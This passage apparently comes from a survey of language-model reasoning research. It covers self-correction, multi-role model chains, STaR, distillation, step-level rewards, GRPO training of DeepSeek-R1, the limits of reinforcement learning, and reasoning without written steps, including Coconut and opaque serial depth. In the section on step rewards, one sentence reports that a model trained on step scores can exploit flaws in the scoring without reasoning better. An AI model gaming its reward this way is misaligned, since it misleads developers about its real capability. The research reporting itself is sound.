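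Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. Claude corrected 74% of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude corrected 20% of its wrong answers but replaced 38% of its right ones with wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Across the BBEH tasks, self-correction tended to help more where other language models had rated the answers easy to verify (a correlation of 0.65).

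Stav and colleagues did not compare the second look with other uses of the same computation, such as a vote over several answers, so some of the gain on SAT may come from the extra attempt rather than the check. The models very rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is better evidence that they were really checking, because a fresh attempt would have got some of those problems wrong. These results show that Huang and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for every kind of reasoning. They concern prompting alone, and training can also teach a model to correct itself.

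### Several models in a chain

Another way to get a less biased check is to have a different model do it, or the same model in a different role. Xia and colleagues' main example of a chain of models is Chain-of-Experts, a method for operations research problems such as scheduling production at the lowest cost.

The "experts" in *Chain-of-Experts* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) are about a dozen roles played by one language model. Each has its own instructions, and some can look up reference material. One explains technical terms, another writes the problem as equations, and others write and review the program that solves it. The same model also acts as a "conductor" that chooses which expert works next. After five turns, the system combines the contributions into a program and runs it. If the program fails, the experts reconsider their work in reverse order until one of them finds a mistake,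 and then the chain runs forward again.

On 37 complex problems, GPT-3.5 solved 0.5% with a direct prompt, 14.6% with ReAct and 25.9% with Chain-of-Experts. Removing the backward review from Chain-of-Experts lowered accuracy to 22.7%, a difference of about one problem. The effect is clearer on a set of 289 simpler problems, where removing the review lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 55.6% and raised the share of programs that failed while running from 7.7% to 12.2%. Removing the special roles and reference material lowered accuracy on the complex problems more, to 18.8%. So most of the improvement came from dividing the work and supplying knowledge, not from correcting errors afterwards.

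The backward review has an advantage over Self-Refine because it starts from the result of running the program. In the paper's example, the system reports that line 41 uses an undefined variable. The programmer role finds nothing wrong with its code, and the modelling role then finds an error in its equations. But error messages don't reveal every mistake, since a program that solves the wrong problem may still run without errors.

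Copies of a model that simply discuss a question lack this kind of outside signal. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's solutions to GSM8K problems and revise their own. After two rounds of this debate, which took nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%. A vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%, and a vote over only three reached 82.5%. In a debate, a model can adopt mistakes from the solutions it reads, which can't happen when the responses are independent.

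### When does a check add information?

A test from July, by Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, shows what happens when a model has to check facts it may never have learned. Four current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 528 questions about chemical compounds and materials. One kind of question asked for the formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The errors, as a percentage of answers that gave a readable value:

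| Method | Molecular formula | Formation energy |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 21.7 | 31.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| Check against a database | 4 | 24 |

The 29.5% figure corrects for a typographical minus sign that the scoring program had misread. Plain self-criticism raised the error rate on formation energies from 31% to 38%, correcting 35 wrong answers but making 55 right ones wrong.

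Polat and colleagues give a formula for the error rate after a check:

e₁ = e₀(1 − d·r) + (1 − e₀)·f·b

Here e₀ is the error rate before the check, d is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and r is the share of those that revision repairs. In the second half of the formula, which covers harm, f is the share of right answers that the check flags by mistake, and b is the share of those that revision makes wrong. For molecular formulas, the database check flagged 82% of the errors, and revision repaired 97% of those. With e₀ = 0.22 and hardly any harm, the formula gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. For formation energies, the check flagged only 19% of the errors, so most of them remained.

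A second detector was added to look for disagreement between several answers from the same model. It flagged about 94% of formation-energy errors, up from a lower share before, but the overall error rate did not fall. For Claude Sonnet 5, it also flagged 94% of the right answers. It couldn't supply the correct value, so the model tried again, and only 46% of the revised answers were right.

This explains why Chain-of-Verification helped with birthplaces and did so little here. Llama 65B could recall many of the birthplaces when asked separately, though it had failed to use them in its lists. A model that never learned a rare compound's formation energy can't supply it, however independently it answers. Similarly, in reasoning, checking a SAT solution statement by statement can reveal a conflict the model had missed, but a model that has misinterpreted a word problem will probably misinterpret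 it the same way again.

Outside information can also mislead. A simple database check flagged 116 of the models' answers about band gaps, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values that differed from the database only because it listed calculated values. Corrections based on those flags would have made the answers worse.

Correcting a fact doesn't correct the later steps that depend on it. On 52 tasks that used a fact in a further calculation or comparison, the model's first answers were 83% accurate. Accuracy was 80% when the system checked only the fact, a difference that could be due to chance. It rose to 90% when the system also calculated the final result from the verified fact and compared it with the model's answer.

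## What changes when models are trained to reason in steps?

A model trained to reason in steps writes them without a special prompt, writes more of them on harder problems, and gets far more of those problems right. Telling it to think step by step no longer helps much. The training seems to create new abilities in some cases and make existing ones more reliable in others, depending on what the model could do beforehand.

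### Learning from its own correct chains

Training a model on worked solutions normally requires someone to write thousands of them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, needed only a handful, because the model wrote the rest itself. Their method repeats a loop:

1. Generate: the model sees a few exemplars with reasoning, then writes a chain and an answer for every question in a training set.
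2. Filter: a program discards the chains that end in a wrong answer.
3. Hint: for each question the model got wrong, the prompt reveals the right answer and the model writes a chain leading to it. The program removes the hint before training, as if the model had needed no help.
4. Train: the original model trains on all the chains that passed, and the result starts the next round.

One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. When a hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, the model only has to explain why a cart holds groceries at that point. Without hints, the loop stalls because questions the model never answers correctly add nothing to the training set. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from below 1% to 32%.

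The results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in percent:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with direct answers | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompt with chains of thought | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Training on direct answers | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On GSM8K, CoT prompting did not help a model this small, while STaR more than tripled its score, though only to 10.7%. On CommonsenseQA, the STaR-trained model nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger that was trained on direct answers. Part of that gain came from leaving the exemplars in the training text. When they were removed, STaR without hints scored 60.9%, hardly better than training the small model on direct answers.

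The filter checks only the answer, so it also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions would let through many bad chains. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that this focus on accuracy often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

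### Learning from a stronger model's chains

A small model can also learn from the chains of a better one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, and trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate them. For comparison, it also had one Qwen model learn by trial and error, without a teacher. Some of the results, in percent (LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems):

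| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, trial and error | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but trailed it on science questions and programming. CoT prompting had hurt most models this small, but that was a limit of prompting, since a model this size can learn to write useful chains. At 32 billion parameters, distillation was also better and cheaper than trial and error. However, it requires a stronger teacher, so developers have to train the strongest model another way.

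### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

A trainer can judge every step of a solution instead of checking only the answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to label steps as correct, incorrect or unclear, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. If a solution correctly derives 5x = 6x − 14 but then concludes that x = 7, checking the answer shows only that there is an error somewhere, while step labels show that it is in the last line, where x should be 14.

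They used the labels to train a reward model, a kind of verifier, to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so three steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.50 give 0.47. They trained a second reward model using only final answers. A version of GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest for each problem.

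The step-based model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of the answer-based model and a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-based model and 61.3% for the vote. Because the two reward models had trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The step-based model again did better, though its step labels came from the large reward model instead of people.

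These experiments tested only how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. Using its scores to train the model that writes the solutions is riskier. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring without reasoning any better. DeepSeek ran into this problem when it tried step rewards for R1, and it also had trouble defining a step and judging whether each one was right. It concluded that step scores were good for ranking solutions but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

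Human step labels are expensive too. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to train a checking model without them. The model reasons about a solution and gets a reward only if its verdict on the whole solution is correct. Its judgement of individual steps also improves, because checking the steps carefully makes a correct verdict more likely.

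### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, and DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, which had only learned to continue text. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate.

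The model was prompted to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers, and neither part scored the reasoning itself. A program compared mathematical answers with the known results and ran code against tests.

For each question, the model wrote 16 chains. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each chain with the others in its group. If r_i is the reward of chain i, its advantage is

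A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Suppose every chain uses the markers properly, so that only correctness differs, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right chain has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other cases work out like this:

| Right chains out of 16 | Advantage of a right chain | Advantage of a wrong chain |
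|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong has no effect, because every attempt gets the same score.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL.

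Here ρ_i is the new probability of chain i divided by its old probability. For a chain with a positive advantage, the value rises as the chain becomes more likely, but only until ρ_i reaches 1 + ε. This cap limits how much one batch of chains can change the model. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every step in a chain, so a faulty step becomes more likely if the answer is right, and a good step becomes less likely if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. Over many chains this should mostly even out, since good steps lead to right answers more often. STaR has the same weakness, but it learns only from chains with right answers, while GRPO also makes chains with wrong answers less likely.

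### Longer chains and higher scores

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a majority vote among sampled answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains grew to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training.

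DeepSeek attributes the growth in chain length entirely to the model's own adaptation. But it also doubled the maximum length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, about four-fifths of the way through training, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The base model's training text also contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Two much smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, gained nothing from the same kind of training and tended to repeat themselves as their chains grew. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3% on the 2024 AIME.

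R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains, applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on a broader set of examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 75% on the 2025 AIME, which was held after R1 was trained, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of its score.

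R1 also generates more tokens for harder problems. It used fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, it averaged 8,793 thinking tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the 366 problems, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly doesn't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with only a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

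Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because the base model had written at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems it rarely solved. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base model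 however many attempts were allowed, so it had apparently learned something new from its teacher.

They also report that the base model already assigned high probability to the trained models' chains, but they checked this on only two problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports their view. It finds that reinforcement learning changed what a model wrote but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

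*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that an attempt should count as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and concludes that training does promote correct reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that the total number of solved problems can hide both gains and losses. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others. Focusing training on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

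More direct evidence comes from tasks that the base model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of a family of artificial puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images could not solve mazes with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes.

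If the Qwen model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times. Its average success rate was therefore almost certainly below 0.05%, though no finite number of failures can prove that it was zero. Going from there to 100% is hard to describe as just making an existing ability more reliable.

Other experiments found limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills but usually failed problems that combined them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first trained on some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model gained nothing, even though it had every separate skill.

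Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, traces much of the disagreement to whether the model, before training, can ever produce a complete solution and whether it can carry out each part of one. If it can do both, training makes its successes more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found. If it can do only the parts, training may teach it to combine them. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions, f and g, learned through reinforcement learning to compute f(g(x)). If the model can't carry out some of the parts, it needs other training first.

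In Qu's own tests with three small models, models that performed every part of a task reliably still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples that combined the parts fixed this. The same failure follows from the arithmetic of GRPO. If a model produces a complete solution once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts contains a success, and the other groups provide no training signal about getting the answer right.

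Qu's account fits most of these results, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar view. It also suggests that the models Yue and colleagues studied, which were trained mainly on problems within the base model's reach, are a poor guide to what longer training on harder problems can do.

### Is it still worth asking for steps?

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues compared prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They gave eight models the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, 25 times under each condition. One prompt ended with "Think step by step." Another told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking.

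Among the five ordinary models, asking for steps raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7). The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, could have been due to chance. The steps also made some answers less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. A model's average accuracy can rise while this share falls if the model starts solving some hard questions half the time but gets some easy ones wrong once or twice. Most of these models wrote some steps even without any instruction.

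The three reasoning models gained little or nothing from the instruction to think step by step. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answers took 20 to 80% longer. A reasoning model can reason before its visible reply, so a prompt for a direct answer doesn't necessarily remove the reasoning. The small differences therefore show that the instruction adds little, but they don't show how much the reasoning itself helps. The results cover one multiple-choice test and models that are now old, but newer models have had more of the same kind of training, so the instruction is unlikely to have become useful again.

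### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

R1's developers noticed that it sometimes reasoned far too long about simple questions, which wastes tokens and can lead to wrong answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and asked how many fruits they had (the correct answer was always two).

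Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, it fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code. Its reasoning would move from an irrelevant detail to the simple answer and then back to the detail. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy rose with more reasoning when the distraction was code. But o3 tended to treat a question as a hard problem when it resembled a famous paradox.

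Some models' results depended on how the researchers varied the length of reasoning. In one setup, they requested more or less reasoning. In the other, they let the model answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% in the second setup, but not in the first. The second setup can't show that length caused the errors, because chains also grow when an attempt is going badly. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did better with a larger reasoning budget, although its longer answers to a given puzzle were less accurate. The decline for Claude Opus 4 appeared in both setups, so it is stronger evidence that extra reasoning can do harm.

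Gema and colleagues designed these questions to provoke failures. On ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as the chains grew.

Later work suggests that training can correct the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer raised accuracy to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overlong reasoning raised it to 77.1%, with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

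### Effort settings and what is left for the prompt

Users can now choose roughly how much a model reasons. In mid-2025, OpenAI's reasoning models offered low, medium and high effort, and Claude models let users cap the number of thinking tokens or switch thinking off. The leading models of late 2026 still have effort levels, such as "high" and "maximum". A higher setting allows or encourages longer reasoning but doesn't fix its length. In tests by Gema and colleagues, larger budgets produced only moderately longer chains. Users can also get a quick answer more reliably with a setting than with an instruction, which many models ignore.

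The prompt no longer has to elicit the steps, but it still has to describe the task. DeepSeek found that exemplars consistently made R1 worse, and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the format of the answer. Exemplars can still help when they contain information the model lacks. In another test by Gema and colleagues, models had to predict grades from several pieces of information, and some models relied on plausible but irrelevant information when they reasoned longer. A few examples with the actual grades largely corrected this, because they showed which information mattered. The fruit questions suggest that leaving out irrelevant material also helps.

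## How much can a model work out without writing steps?

A model can combine two or three facts, or do a short calculation, before it writes its first word. Without written steps, the leading models in mid-2026 could answer about half of the questions that take a person three minutes. Written steps let models do far more, and most recent progress has come from them. Researchers have also trained small models to reason without words, by gradually removing the written steps or by replacing them with the network's internal numbers.

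### Two facts in one pass

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to combine the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. This is a two-hop question, and Lennon is the bridge entity that connects the hops. A model can write his name as an intermediate step, but if it answers directly, it has to identify him and recall his wife within a single forward pass.

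In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge entity inside six models with 32 to 80 layers. For every token, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The researchers copied a layer's hidden state at the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the numbers stood for. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the bridge entity was present in that layer.

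When the models answered correctly, this test found the bridge entity for 46 to 75% of the questions. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average. The final answer first appeared around layer 17, at the last word of the question. Between those layers, attention carried information from the first position to the last, and blocking that route often changed the answer. The early layers thus did the first hop, and the later layers did the second.

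Biran and colleagues suggest that the compositionality gap, where a model can answer both halves of a question but not the whole, often arises because the model identifies the bridge entity, which links the two halves, too late. If it identifies Lennon only after the layers where the fact about his wife is available, it can't use that fact. To test this, they ran each failed question again and put a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to process it. For 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

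That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as fixed if any pair worked. The timing also explains only part of the problem. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but most of the differences were small. The largest was in Llama 3 8B, where it appeared around layer 12 in failures and layer 9 in successes.

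### Right answers without the second hop

A model could answer correctly without finding Lennon, because "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear in the same texts and it could connect them directly. Biran and colleagues therefore dropped questions that a model still got right when part of the question was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". Pan and colleagues describe a study in which removing such shortcuts cut accuracy by nearly a factor of three. They also cite work on arithmetic in which models treated subtraction as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. That shortcut worked on problems with a fixed layout but failed when the statements came in a different order.

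Made-up facts rule out this kind of shortcut, because no earlier text can link them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned made-up facts through extra training. They failed to combine two made-up facts but could succeed when one was real, so combining facts depends partly on how the model learned them. Pan and colleagues report that small models trained from scratch first memorise separate facts and learn to combine them only much later in training. They also report that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops.

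Newer models do better with real facts. Greenblatt tested them in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), with questions designed to make guessing and memorised links unhelpful. One asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. The best results, in percent:

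| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Filler tokens contributed to these scores. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt rejected any response with visible reasoning, though he sees a small chance that some of the remaining responses used hidden reasoning. On four-hop questions, every model did about as well as guessing.

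The models seem to struggle mainly with recalling facts in sequence. When the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each hop and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of those with four hops. Models were better at adding several recalled numbers, which they can look up in parallel. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168) in all 128 attempts. A harder task was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead), which requires looking up a name after adding. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler.

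### Three minutes of human work

Counting hops works only for one kind of question. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, compares many kinds by how long people take to complete them. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues summarise their study in a blog post, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other areas. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

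Their main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model solves half of. If a model solves 80% of one-minute questions, 50% of three-minute questions and 20% of ten-minute questions, its time horizon is three minutes, even though it answers almost at once. The researchers fit a curve to all the results and find where it crosses 50%.

They also measured difficulty by the number of tokens a reasoning model needs. OpenAI's o3-mini tried each question eight times, and its shortest successful chain set the question's length. The results for both measures:

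| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% confidence interval for the doubling time | 167–691 days | 341–571 days |
| Projection for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The token horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 performs the equivalent of 1,500 written tokens internally, because it may know a shorter method than o3-mini or remember the answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the time horizon measures reasoning imperfectly because some of their questions test factual recall. A model that memorises more facts would get a longer horizon without reasoning any better. The human times are also uncertain, because the researchers had no measurements for some benchmarks and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. The trend stayed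 roughly the same when they kept only questions with measured times. Forcing a reasoning model to answer at once may instead lower its score, because the situation is unfamiliar.

The study extends Greenblatt's December 2025 estimate in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. He used only easy mathematics problems, with human times estimated by a model, and found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. His figure for Opus 4.5 is slightly higher than the newer study's figure for GPT-5.5, a later model, probably because the two studies used different questions.

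Progress with written reasoning looks faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon doubled every 182 days on software tasks that models carry out as agents. At that rate, it grows about 16-fold in two years, compared with about fourfold at the 373-day doubling time for answers without steps. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and they attribute most gains since then to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a forward pass. This fits how developers have trained reasoning models. But the two trends come from different kinds of task, and the confidence interval for answers without steps extends down to 167 days, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

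### Removing the steps one token at a time

Training can also move reasoning from the text into the network. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that wrote out its steps, then removed them from the training text a little at a time. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, the model adds 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. The training text gives all digits in reverse order, which makes the steps easier to predict:

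| Stage | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

As the written steps are removed in stages during training, the model has to do more of the calculation internally, guided by the steps that remain. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy this way, and it answered about 11 times as fast as a model that wrote the steps. When it was trained without ever seeing steps, the same model got 29% of the answers right for two four-digit numbers and none for two nine-digit numbers. A few layers can in principle solve multiplication directly, so this result is consistent with the theorems about fixed depth. The written steps helped the model learn a method that it could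 then carry out without them.

The method had limits even in multiplication. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still had to write some of the steps, but it stayed above 70% accuracy with the rest removed and ran four times as fast as with the full chain. Word problems were harder. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after Deng and colleagues gradually removed them, and 38% after training on answers alone. For Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 74%, 31% and 28%, so gradual removal hardly helped. Word problems may be harder to solve without written steps because each needs its own sequence of operations, while multiplication always follows the same procedure.

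### Feeding hidden states back

A second approach replaces the written steps with hidden states. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the model's last hidden state back as the next input instead of first turning it into a token. Unlike a filler token, a hidden state carries a result into the next pass, so Coconut adds serial computation as written steps do.

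The training again replaced written steps gradually, starting with the first, but put one or two hidden states in the place of each. The tests used GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through statements like "Every yumpus is a rempus". The results, in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
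| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Gradual training, with pause tokens instead of hidden states | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Gradual training, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Hidden states, without gradual training | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, Coconut recovered about two-thirds of the gain from written steps while generating a third as many tokens. The hidden states contributed to this gain, because gradual training with nothing in their place reached only 21.6% accuracy.

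Hao and colleagues explain the success on ProsQA differently. They argue that a hidden state can represent several paths at once, while a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 33%, to one concept after the first hidden state, but after the second it gave 87% to a concept on a different branch. They compare this to a search that explores all branches level by level. But models without hidden-state steps did almost as well, so the gain must come mainly from the gradual training.

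Later methods give the hidden states more guidance. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI (2025) trains a model both to answer correctly and to match the hidden states of a model that writes its steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for every hidden step, which makes training more stable. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests Coconut and CODI on models of up to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists further designs from 2026, including "full-bandwidth transformers", which can pass internal states forward through the whole context window.

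### Counting the longest unwritten computation

The number of layers gives a rough idea of how much serial computation a model can do between written tokens, but it isn't always clear what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore uses opaque serial depth, which is the length, in basic operations, of the longest computation that doesn't pass through a point people can interpret, such as a written token. Each operation may combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds, one to add each pair and one to add the two sums.

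Their simplest example is a small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Multiplications in the same layer happen in parallel and count once:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add | Apply a simple function | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

A cleverer arrangement might compute the same result in fewer rounds. The formal definition takes the shortest possible one:

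Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P),

where C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function f, and P is any path through it. The size limit excludes a giant table that simply lists the answer to every possible input. Nobody can search through all circuits, so in practice the count gives an upper limit.

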